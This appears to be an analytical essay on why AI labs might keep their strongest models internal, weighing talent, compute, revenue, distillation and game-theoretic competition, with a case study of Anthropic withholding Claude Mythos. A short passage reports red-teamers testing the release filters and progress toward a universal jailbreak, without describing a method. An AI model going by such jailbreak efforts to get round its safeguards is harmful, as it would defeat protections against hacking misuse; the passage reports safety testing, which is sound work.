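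Google kept LaMDA back for another year, apart from a small public trial. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported that Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks, because a chatbot that answered questions directly might replace web searches and the advertising that funded the rest of its business. Google announced Bard, a chatbot running on a smaller version of LaMDA, in February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain in March.

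Google did not release LaMDA when it lost two of its leading chatbot researchers, but competition from ChatGPT led it to do so in about two months. Google could afford to keep withholding the model indefinitely, but it had a search business to protect, which made it more sensitive to ChatGPT than a lab without such a business would have been.

Alphabet's change of course also carried a risk with investors, because a hurried release can cost a company more than a late one. On 8 February, the company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after Bard gave a wrong answer in a promotional video.

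In August 2024 Google rehired Shazeer and De Freitas, along with some of their staff, and licensed Character.AI's technology. The Wall Street Journal put the cost at $2.7 billion. That sum also covered the licence and bought out Character.AI's investors, so Google paid less than that for the two men themselves. But the newspaper reported that people at Google widely saw Shazeer's return as the main reason for the deal. He became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, the family of models that had replaced LaMDA.

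Google's case supports premise 2, with two qualifications. First, Google offered the public no chatbot, so its researchers had no product in use. Researchers at a lab that sells a good model and keeps a better one would have a product to be proud of and the better model to work with. Second, the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI have produced famous mathematical proofs, a kind of use that LaMDA never had.

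The other qualification is that Shazeer and De Freitas left a year before any rival had a popular chatbot. A lab can therefore lose people by withholding a model even when it has no competition, and those people may then become competitors, as these two did.

### Other evidence on where researchers go

In 2025, SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, reported that 80 percent of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. OpenAI had by far the most popular product at the time, so popularity with the public evidently didn't decide these moves. But the figures don't include people's reasons, and Anthropic's rapid growth made its shares attractive.

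Money can also help a lab with a weak product attract researchers. Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. That summer Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Altman said it had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta also hired Gross away from Safe Superintelligence after Sutskever refused to sell the lab. Safe Superintelligence had released nothing, but according to Sutskever, nobody else there went to Meta.

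Some researchers leave because they think their lab releases too much, or too soon. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 after disagreements over its direction and its approach to safety. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic later that month. Employees of both companies are now telling Axios that their unreleased models may be too dangerous to sell, so a release could drive away some of the people a lab most needs to make those models safe.

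The evidence on researchers is anecdotal except for SignalFire's figures, which don't separate the effect of withholding a model from the effects of pay, growth or management. The evidence shows that some valuable people will leave over a decision to withhold and others over a decision to release, but not which group is larger. In the best-documented case, Google could withstand losing the researchers and changed its mind about withholding only when it feared for its main source of income.

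## What a lab gains by using its best model only itself

A lab can use a model and sell it at the same time. Anthropic's engineers can write code with one copy without taking anything away from a customer who is using another. Much of the benefit people attribute to keeping a model internal comes from having built it, and the lab gets that benefit even if it sells the model to everyone.

Premise 3, that internal use doesn't make up for lost sales, depends on what the lab gains by not selling. Not selling helps only where selling would interfere with the lab's own use. Selling interferes because customers take up computing power that the lab could use itself, and because rivals learn from a model that is on sale.

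### Faster research

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), describes how a lab could use its best model for AI research. AI systems would propose ideas, write the code to test them, run the experiments and add the successful changes to the lab's own code. The lab would finish its next model sooner, and that model would speed up work on the one after it, so a small advantage could grow into a large lead.

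Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. But Anthropic can pursue that plan while selling Claude, as it does now.

Suppose a new model doubles the speed of a lab's research when all the lab's computers are used for research, and raises that speed by 80 percent when some of them are serving customers. The lab gets most of the speedup even if it releases the model, and withholding it adds only the last 20 percentage points.

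### Computing power that customers would use

Anthropic's spending gives a rough limit on how much computing power a lab could free for research by withholding its best model. The company spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026, mostly for research and development. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the share used to serve customers at less than a third. If all the rest went to research, shutting down the service completely would let Anthropic increase its research computing by at most half. Withholding only the best model would free much less, because most customers would switch to an older model, which also takes computing power to run.

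The strongest models can be unusually expensive to run, though. *Release tension* notes that Anthropic charged five times as much for Claude Mythos as for Opus 4.6, its best public model in April, and takes this as a sign that Mythos needs far more computing power. Anthropic was already limiting how much customers could use Claude at busy times of day. By offering Mythos only to invited companies, it could add customers as it had the computing power to serve them.

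That month, Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* asked whether talk of dangerous models was a cover story for a lack of computing power. The two motives are hard to tell apart until the lab gets more computers. A lab that was short of them would probably then sell the model, while one worried about hacking would wait until it had safeguards. Anthropic did say it would curb Mythos's hacking abilities before a public release.

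A shortage of computers isn't in itself a good reason to withhold a model, because a lab can raise the price until demand fits its capacity, or rent more capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to something other than frontier AI, so there is a lot of capacity that labs could bid for. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceX, a competitor, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

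Anthropic's prospectus still lists access to computing power as a major risk. The company's main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which need computers for their own AI products and could put those first. The computing power a lab frees by withholding its best model is therefore most valuable in the months before the lab can get more elsewhere.

### What rivals would get from the model

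If a lab sells a model that is good at AI research, its rivals can buy access and speed up their own research. This harms the lab only to the extent that its model is better than what the rivals would otherwise use. A rival with a comparable model gains almost nothing by renting another. Under Premise 4, such a rival exists, so a lab gains very little by denying rivals its model in the situation where the argument from competition is strongest. It would gain much more if it were far ahead, but then it would be under less pressure to release.

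A lab can also refuse to sell to particular rivals while still selling to everyone else. After SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would cut off Cursor's access to its models from 12 November, citing its experience of Elon Musk's companies breaking contracts. According to *The Great Segmentation*, an investor's 2026 blog post, Cursor responded that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of its traffic and that Anthropic was letting it use more of Claude. OpenAI's refusal did Cursor little harm because another lab was willing to supply it.

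Distillation is a more serious worry, because it lets a developer copy some of a stronger model's abilities without having to discover how to produce them. This is especially useful to developers with little computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

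In February 2026 Anthropic complained of "industrial-scale" distillation by three Chinese labs. *Release tension* argues that the surest way to prevent distillation is to deny would-be distillers any access to the model. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that withholding models also makes economic sense, because OpenAI and Anthropic have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that open-weight developers, mostly Chinese, then distil and turn into cheap commodities.

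Even if a lab's closest rival has an equally good model, developers further behind could learn a lot by distilling the lab's model, and withholding it prevents that. But those developers can distil any strong model on sale. If Anthropic withholds a model and OpenAI sells an equally good one, Chinese labs can distil OpenAI's. Anthropic would then lose the sales and protect only those abilities that no public model has.

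### Better products than customers can build

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes Big Technology, argued in July 2026 that a lab's best strategy depends on how far ahead it is. If one or two labs are far ahead, they should sell access to their models at a high markup. If several labs are about even, competition drives down the price of access, and the profits go to whoever builds the best products with the models.

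Kantrowitz thought OpenAI and Anthropic had a narrow lead that wouldn't last. They would end up competing on products anyway, so their best move might be to keep their strongest models to themselves and use them to build software that nobody could match with an older model. Established software companies would be vulnerable because many have ageing products and rigid organisations.

However, a narrow lead doesn't leave much time. If a rival is three months behind, the lab has three months when only it can build these products. In that time, it would need to win customers who would stay even after other companies could build something as good.

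A lab that used its best model only itself would also have to understand the industries it could otherwise sell to. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a researcher at a frontier lab says that labs have "incredibly less domain expertise" in every field other than AI, and so have a strong incentive to trade with everyone else. An insurance company, for example, knows which parts of its work a better model could do, and it will pay for access without the lab having to learn anything about insurance.

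Kantrowitz names lost API revenue and Sam Altman's opposition as two more obstacles. "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing," Altman said that week. The lost revenue is the more reliable obstacle, since Altman could change his mind. OpenAI has since built much stronger models than it sells, though it has cited safety as the reason for holding them back. The compromise some people described to Mills in November, in which labs keep their strongest models and sell products built with them, looks a lot like Kantrowitz's scenario. Labs might adopt it to reduce danger even if it lost them money.

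A lab can get part of the commercial benefit by keeping its best model out of its API while still selling it to anyone through its own coding tool. *Release tension* points out that many businesses like Cursor because it lets them swap one lab's model for another's. If Cursor can't offer the best model, some of those businesses may move to the lab's own tool, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

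### When withholding pays

These gains can be set against the lost sales. Withholding pays when

*vC* + *H* > *P*

where *C* is the cost of the computing power that customers would have used, *v* is what the lab gains from each dollar of that computing power when it uses it for research, and *H* is the harm the lab avoids by not helping its rivals. *P* is the profit from the sales it gives up. The cost of the computing power has to be left out of that profit, or it would count twice.

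Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 give a rough idea of how large *v* would have to be. It had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent less than $3 billion on computing power to serve customers, so each dollar of that spending brought in at least $5.50. If rivals learned nothing from Claude (*H* = 0), Anthropic would gain by withholding only if a dollar of extra computing power was worth more than $5.50 to its research. If selling Claude did $4 billion of harm by helping rivals, the threshold would drop to about $4.10. Both thresholds would be somewhat lower after subtracting other selling costs, such as sales staff. The figures also cover everything Anthropic sold, and its best model might earn more or less per dollar than the rest.

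Forlini gives a lower ratio for the second quarter, a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar of computing power. That includes the computers Anthropic used for research, so it understates the revenue per dollar spent on the computers that serve customers. The ratio has risen quickly. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing power for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, and that by the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents and had made an operating profit of $974 million. Withholding its best model would cost Anthropic a great deal now, though it would have cost little in early 2025.

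OpenAI's threshold was much lower, at least in 2025, when each dollar it spent on providing its services brought in about $1.70. It would therefore have given up less revenue than Anthropic for each computer it freed.

Nobody outside the labs knows what *v* is. One former employee of a frontier lab told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If *v* were 10, both companies should withhold. But the figure was an illustration, and it describes the average value of research computing. Anthropic already gives research about twice as much computing power as it gives customers, so it is probably already running its most promising experiments and would use extra computers for less promising ones.

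Revenue can also pay for research computers. Anthropic gets back $5.50 for each dollar of computing power it uses to serve customers. A lab that thinks research is extremely valuable may therefore want to sell more, unless there is no more computing power to rent or buy.

Timing also favours selling, because a research breakthrough may take a year or more to earn anything, and the lab has to pay its suppliers in the meantime.

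### As models take over more of the research

Stix and colleagues expect the balance to shift towards withholding, because both *v* and *H* should rise as AI gets better at AI research. Researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable workers. If a lab could go from hundreds of them to the equivalent of tens of millions, its progress might speed up so much that the income from selling access would "pale" in comparison. Labs are also racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally smarter than people. If the first lab to build AGI gains an advantage nobody can overcome, it makes little sense to let competitors use the models that lead up to AGI.

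The argument is strong because being first could be so valuable that even a slightly better chance of it could justify withholding a model. If being first is worth $5 trillion, for example, an extra percentage point of probability is worth $50 billion, or about nine months of Anthropic's sales at its recent rate.

But withholding could also reduce the lab's chances, since the lost revenue would have paid for computers. The International AI Safety Report, one of the sources that Stix and colleagues cite for a "winner takes all" market, reasons that the leading lab can quickly capture a large market because a model costs a lot to train but only a few cents per query to run. This reasoning favors release, since a lab can only capture that market by selling.

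The early examples in the Apollo report show that a lab can delay releasing a model, but not that it did so to get ahead in research. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is limited. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. It finished Voice Engine, a speech system, in late 2022 and didn't make it available until early 2024. In both cases, OpenAI said it used the time for safety work.

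### What researchers expected in 2025

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers whether organisations that built AI systems capable of significantly speeding up AI research would deploy those systems or keep them internal. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so in the past, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

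Of the twenty who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such models internal and four expected a public release. The other six thought it would depend on the company or on government action, or that labs would do some of each, for example by selling weaker versions. Field and colleagues also report that 17 of the 25 made the looser prediction that labs would increasingly reserve such systems for internal use.

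The table shows how many of the 25 interviews contained each argument.

| Argument | Favours | Interviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selling the model would help competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Computing power is limited | Internal use | 10 |
| Others could misuse, copy or distil the model | Internal use | 6 |
| Labs need revenue and investment | Public release | 10 |
| Governments would step in | Public release | 7 |
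| Some labs' business model or culture favours openness | Public release | 6 |
| Outside customers have expertise that labs lack | Public release | 4 |
| The knowledge would leak anyway | Public release | 3 |

One person could raise arguments on both sides, so these are not votes. The two most common arguments for internal use are about rivals and computing power, which are what put internal use in conflict with sales. The most common argument for release is about money, and some participants also said that no lab could afford to hold a model back while its competitors released theirs. One startup founder said, "Holding a model back is expensive." The founder thought researchers worried too much about superintelligence and too little about the $20 billion a year that a lab has to raise.

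The argument that governments would intervene is weaker than the number of participants who made it suggests. One expected the FBI to raid a lab that kept such a model to itself. Others meant evaluations, transparency rules and access for government agencies, all of which a lab could accept without selling the model.

The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten came through personal contacts or recommendations, and seven were invited because they had published on AI that automates research or improves itself. Field alone identified the arguments in the transcripts, so nobody checked whether a second reader would count them the same way. The researchers used Claude to sort participants by whether they expected internal use, release or something in between.

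The question was also quite loose, because it covered any AI system that could contribute meaningfully to building frontier models. Labs arguably sell such systems already, since Claude Code and Codex write the kind of software that AI labs need. On that reading, the four who expected public release have been right so far. The ten who expected internal use look better if the question is about each lab's strongest model. However, insiders told Mills that labs held those models back for safety reasons, and safety wasn't among the most common arguments in 2025.

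## How much of the best model rivals can force a lab to release

Premise 4 is that at least one rival has a comparable model and will release it. How much a lab can hold back therefore depends on rivals' release decisions as well as their research.

### Working out the gap in months

Suppose a lab has a lead of three months, so its best internal model is three months ahead of its rival's best internal model. The rival's public model is two months behind the rival's own best. The lab's best model is then five months ahead of anything the rival sells. If the lab wants its public model to be one month better than the rival's, it can keep the other four months to itself. In general:

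months a lab can hide = lead + rival's internal–public gap − margin

The margin is how far ahead of the rival's public model the lab wants its own public model to be. If the rival's gap grows from two months to six, the lab can hide eight months instead of four without making any progress of its own. When one lab withholds more, the others can more easily do the same.

A lab can use this formula without knowing what its rival is hiding, because it can estimate the five months directly by testing the rival's public model against its own best. Hidden models still matter, because a rival holding back six months of progress could release it all at once, and the lab would need time to respond. Anthropic took nine weeks after announcing Claude Mythos Preview to release a model of similar strength to the public. If customers switched at the speed Zhang and colleagues estimated for OpenRouter's customers,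 a lab that took nine weeks to respond would lose about two thirds of the share it would eventually lose by never responding.

A lab can choose how far ahead of its rivals' models its released model is, and the demand model roughly estimates how much market share that margin is worth. Suppose three equal labs each have 27 percent of the market. If one of them sells a model that is a month ahead of the others, its share rises to about 32 percent. By giving up that margin, it could hide one more month of progress, but it would lose about five percentage points of market share. It could even sell a model worse than its rivals' if it had a strong enough reason to withhold. So rivals can't strictly force a lab to release anything, but they can make it lose more market share for each extra month it withholds.

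When a lab has several rivals, the one with the best public model matters most, even if another has better research. Suppose a second rival is five months behind the lab but sells every model as soon as it is finished. The lab can now hide only four months (5 + 0 − 1), even if the first rival hides six. Open-weight models could have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best of them are about four and a half months behind the public frontier, so these models would limit what a lab could hide even if every closed rival held back.

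The formula also shows that competition puts more pressure on the weaker lab. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another, and each insists on releasing a model a month ahead of the other's. They can't both succeed, so each release prompts another until the weaker lab has released its best model. The leader can then stay a month ahead while holding back two months of progress. It would have to release its best model only if its lead were no bigger than the margin it wanted. If both labs are content to match each other, neither has to release anything more.

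### The leading lab in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In late 2025, OpenBrain finishes a model called Agent-1 and uses it for AI research while selling the weaker Agent-0. Early the next year, several public models match or beat Agent-0, including one with open weights. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1.

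In late 2026, as rivals seem to be catching up again, OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1. Agent-1 is already on sale, so releasing a cheaper version doesn't reveal anything OpenBrain was hiding.

OpenBrain becomes more secretive in 2027. Agent-2 triples the pace of its work on algorithms, and the company decides not to release the model. OpenBrain cites the model's dangers, but it also wants to concentrate on its own research. It also keeps Agent-3 inside the company. In July, OpenBrain sells Agent-3-mini, which is weaker and ten times cheaper than Agent-3 but still far better than other public models.

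AI 2027 shows that release competition can coexist with a large gap between a lab's internal and public models, but it isn't evidence that a lab would behave this way, because the rivals' actions are invented. OpenBrain's rivals make it release something in early 2026, but in 2027 it can satisfy the market with a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, because no rival sells anything close to Agent-3. If one did, Agent-3-mini would be the second-best product, and OpenBrain would have to decide whether the model's low price made up for that.

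### Ways to release part of a model

A lab can release a smaller model like Agent-3-mini, which costs less to run, and keep its full capability to itself. It can also release part of a model by blocking some of its abilities, restricting who can use it, or putting it in the lab's own products without selling API access. These methods differ a lot in how much capability the lab keeps to itself.

Blocking some of a model's abilities may withhold very little of what customers want. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has filters that detect distillation attempts and requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and pass them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, for selected users, lacks some of those filters. Anthropic reported that more than 95 percent of Fable sessions never triggered a filter, and that Fable performed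 as well as Mythos in those sessions. Fable was therefore almost as useful as Mythos to a programmer, but much less useful to someone looking for security flaws.

A lab could use the same method to protect its advantage in research. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research. If this filter worked, the lab could earn money from a strong model without speeding up its rivals. Such a filter would be hard to build because much AI research looks like ordinary programming, which brings in the most revenue.

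Restricting who can use a model keeps back much more. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes a programme that gave Mythos Preview to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free usage, so the programme did little to replace ordinary sales. It may have been good advertising, though. *Release tension* reports that the board of an Asian bank called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access too.

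When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it briefly offered the model only through its own products. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), paying users of ChatGPT and Codex got the model on 23 April, and developers got API access the next day because, OpenAI said, the API needed different safeguards. A longer restriction might draw customers away from tools like Cursor, but a day is too short to do so.

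### Claude Mythos, from February to June 2026

The best real test of premise 4 so far is Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview while OpenAI kept releasing models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version of Mythos |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and offers it to selected partners |
| 14 April | OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security workers |
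| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to paying users |
| 7 May | OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its existing partners |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview says the company held the model back largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, which can help both people who repair software and people who attack it. Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require this decision, so the company could have reversed it whenever it felt pressure from competitors.

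OpenAI answered a week later with a much wider limited release. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also objected to deciding centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and expected its existing kinds of safeguards to be good enough for a broad release of stronger models. Nine days later it released GPT-5.5. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), it then announced a more permissive version for vetted users, so by May OpenAI was using the two-level arrangement that Anthropic adopted in June.

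GPT-5.5 came closer to Mythos on some tests than on others. The first row below shows scores on long command-line tasks, and the second shows scores on very hard academic questions answered without tools. The GPT-5.5 score in the second row is for the more expensive Pro version.

| Test | GPT-5.5 (public) | Opus 4.7 (public) | Mythos Preview (withheld) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82.7% | 69.4% | 82.0% |
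| Humanity's Last Exam | 43.1% | 46.9% | 56.8% |

The scores come from OpenAI's announcement and Business Today (2026). On the academic questions, Anthropic could sell Opus 4.7, stay ahead of OpenAI and still hold back Mythos, which scored ten points higher. On the command-line tasks, OpenAI's public model had caught up with Mythos. Anthropic could have matched that model only by selling Mythos or something about as good, so premise 4 was true on these tasks even in its strong form.

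Anthropic waited almost seven more weeks. Meanwhile, GPT-5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, with 60 points to Opus 4.7's 57. Mythos might well have taken first place if Anthropic had sold it. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 took first place in June.

### Whether Anthropic lost customers

Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost much business because of the delay. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, and in the spring it overtook OpenAI among the businesses that use Ramp. Towards AI's *Open Models Find Their Role as Agent Token Bills Rise* reports that in May Anthropic's shares of both usage and spending rose on Vercel, which routes developers' requests to different models. Among coding agents, its models accounted for 28 percent of tokens and 70 percent of spending.

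Anthropic had also kept improving the models it sold. Its best public model was Opus 4.6 when it announced Mythos, Opus 4.7 by the time OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.8 by June. Many programmers had little reason to leave Anthropic, because Opus 4.7 scored 64.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests models on real software problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6 percent.

These figures, like Anthropic's fundraising that spring, are evidence against the claim that a lab has to sell its best model. But we can't tell from them what would have happened to a lab whose public models fell well behind, because Anthropic's didn't. Seven weeks is also a short time for large companies to change suppliers. And since Anthropic was short of computing power, it might have struggled to serve many more customers even if Mythos had attracted them.

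### What decided the date

Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the company released Fable 5 in June because its safeguards were ready. Her explanation is consistent with what Anthropic had planned before OpenAI responded. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, on the day of the April announcement, that Anthropic didn't intend to make Mythos Preview generally available and wanted to try new safeguards on an Opus model first. Anthropic kept to the first part of that plan and never released Mythos Preview to the public. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of a new model, as Anthropic (2026) explains in their system card.

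Anthropic released Fable with imperfect safeguards. In one programme, people hired or invited to break them spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the filters on almost any request. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic set the filters so cautiously that they blocked some harmless requests, and said it did this to release the model sooner.

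That hurry is the best sign that competition mattered. A lab with no rivals could have spent another month making the filters less annoying. Nolan also notes that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public, when a new flagship product would have helped. Neither fact is strong evidence, because Anthropic also says it wants as many people as possible to benefit from its models. Competition may have brought the release forward by some weeks, but it didn't make Anthropic respond to GPT-5.5 immediately.

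A shortage of computing power is harder to rule out. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 cost $10 and $50, so Fable was probably much cheaper to run. Anthropic had also started renting computers from SpaceX in May. A company held back only by a shortage of computers might have released a model at about the same time. But Anthropic was still short of computers. It planned to include Fable in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra until it had more capacity. It could have rationed Mythos the same way in April, which suggests the shortage wasn't the main obstacle.

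The US government was involved in deciding who could use Mythos 5, but there is no public sign that it chose the June date. Its clearest effect came afterwards, when it used export controls to interrupt the release of Fable 5.

Safeguards are therefore the most likely reason that Anthropic didn't release a Mythos-level model in April. Fable came out 15 weeks after the first internal use of Mythos, near the short end of the three to six months that Nardo guessed for a typical lag.

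### A head start for defenders

Giving a model to selected users first can be useful even if the lab will soon sell it to everyone. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out how long a lab should let people who protect software use a new model before attackers can get it.

In the game, the lab moves first by choosing how many weeks only defenders have the model. Defenders and attackers then race to fix or exploit flaws in software. A defender has to find the flaw, write a repair (a patch), test it and ship it, and users take about nine weeks to install it everywhere. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or work backwards from a patch a defender has shipped. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on which AI model it has.

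If a step succeeds with probability *p* each week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues estimate that an attacker using Mythos Preview has a 31 percent chance each week of finding a flaw and then a 26 percent chance of turning it into a working attack. That takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The same calculation, for a single flaw and leaving aside attacks copied from patches, gives these averages:

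| Who has Mythos | Weeks until attackers are ready | Weeks until defenders ship a patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both sides | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defenders only | 11.7 | 10.2 |

When both sides get the better model, both work faster, but the attackers' lead grows from a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defenders get it, they ship the patch a week and a half before the attackers are ready. If nobody gets it, the attackers keep their original lead of a week and a half. This is a reason to release the model only to defenders, but not to keep it entirely inside the lab.

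A longer head start protects more people, but the lab pays for each week of delay. It chooses the window that maximises

defenders' welfare − (cost of delay per week × weeks of delay)

Landolt and colleagues find that the best window for Mythos is 12 weeks with one flaw to repair and 24 weeks with two. The 24-week window cuts the frequency of attacks to 0.27, compared with 0.34 under an immediate public release. When they varied their estimates of the models' abilities at random, a limited release was best for Mythos in 95 percent of the trials.

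The length of the window is much less certain than the case for having one. GPT-5.1, an AI model, estimated the weekly chances of success while playing five security experts who had read the benchmark results. Some of these estimates may be far too low. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. In the game, Mythos has a 29 percent chance of doing that job in a week. The researchers also had to assume a cost of delay, since labs don't publish one, and the best window became shorter when they raised it.

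The game has a single defender, so it can't show how many organisations should get early access. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a public release lets a wider range of people defend themselves. It also warns that people may be less prepared if a long delay ends in a sudden jump in what the public can use.

Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs for later work, but it would affect their result. If a rival sells a better product, each week of delay becomes more expensive for the lab. If the rival openly sells a model that is equally good at hacking, attackers can use that one, and defenders lose their head start whatever the first lab does. GPT-5.5 came fairly close to Mythos Preview at hacking. In a simulated attack on a small, undefended company network, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts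 and GPT-5.5 in three. OpenAI had put filters on the public version of GPT-5.5, so the head start depended on those filters as well as on Anthropic holding back Mythos Preview.

Fable 5 let Anthropic avoid much of what it would have lost by delaying. In the game, a lab can keep a model's hacking skills from attackers only by withholding the whole model. After nine weeks, Anthropic started selling the model with filters that blocked its hacking skills for everyone except its partners. As long as the filters worked, defenders kept their head start and Anthropic had a product to compete with GPT-5.5.

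## When labs would hold back together without being made to

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026 while OpenAI kept releasing models. If OpenAI had held back too, neither lab could have used a stronger model to take the other's customers, and both would have had longer to work on safeguards. Labs can hold back together without a contract if each prefers to hold back when its rivals do. This preference depends on what a lab would gain by releasing alone and how soon its rivals would respond.

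### Three games the labs might be playing

Game theorists describe such choices with a table of payoffs. In the table below, two labs, A and B, have each finished a very strong model and must decide whether to release it. Each pair of numbers gives A's payoff, then B's. The units are arbitrary, and a payoff covers everything the lab cares about, including sales, research and any harm it wants to avoid.

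In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by releasing, whatever the other does:

| | B withholds | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A withholds | 10, 10 | 4, 16 |
| A releases | 16, 4 | 8, 8 |

If B withholds, A gets 16 by releasing and 10 by withholding. If B releases, A gets 8 by releasing and 4 by withholding. B faces the same payoffs, so both release and get 8 each, although each would get 10 if both withheld. The labs face these incentives if customers move quickly to the better model and the harm from a release falls mostly on outsiders.

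The stag hunt takes its name from a story of Rousseau's about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. The only difference from the prisoner's dilemma is that a lab that releases alone gets 9 instead of 16:

| | B withholds | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A withholds | 10, 10 | 4, 9 |
| A releases | 9, 4 | 8, 8 |

Now A prefers to do whatever it expects B to do. If A thinks B will withhold with probability *q*, it expects a payoff of 10*q* + 4(1 − *q*) from withholding and 9*q* + 8(1 − *q*) from releasing, so it should withhold only if *q* is above 0.8.

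The danger of releasing a model can turn a prisoner's dilemma between labs into a stag hunt, where each lab prefers to hold back as long as the others do. The only lab selling a model that helps hackers can expect lawsuits, angry governments and most of the blame. If a rival already sells a similar model, hackers can use that one, so a second release adds less harm. Releasing can therefore be risky for the first lab but fairly safe for one that follows.

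In a race to release first, a lab wants to release before its rival but not at the same time:

| | B withholds | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A withholds | 10, 10 | 6, 16 |
| A releases | 16, 6 | 5, 5 |

The labs are in this game if a launch is expensive and early customers tend to stay. Two labs that launch together share the customers and may not recover their costs. If lab A expects lab B to release in June, it should release in May. B can work this out and choose April, so the dates keep getting earlier. OpenAI's hurry to launch ChatGPT ahead of Anthropic looks a lot like this.

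In all three games, both labs prefer joint withholding to joint release. If they cared only about sales, they probably wouldn't. In the market that Zhang and colleagues describe, three equal labs have 27 percent each and open-weight models have most of the rest. If all three labs released a model three and a half months better than the ones on sale, each lab's share would rise to about 30 percent, at the expense of open-weight models. By withholding together, each lab therefore gives up about three percentage points of market share, which a modest gain in safety or research could outweigh. But a lab that released alone would get 46 percent, a gain of 19 points. The calculation leaves out any extra spending that better models would attract.

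### What a cartel would do

If labs cared only about profit, they would keep releasing models even if they colluded. Zhang and colleagues show this with a game in which two identical labs share a market with open-weight models. The best model either lab could sell improves by about one standard deviation a year. Each month, each lab either pays a fixed cost to release a new model at that level or keeps selling its old one. Customers choose between the models according to the demand formula, and labs keep 60 percent of their revenue as profit before the cost of releases.

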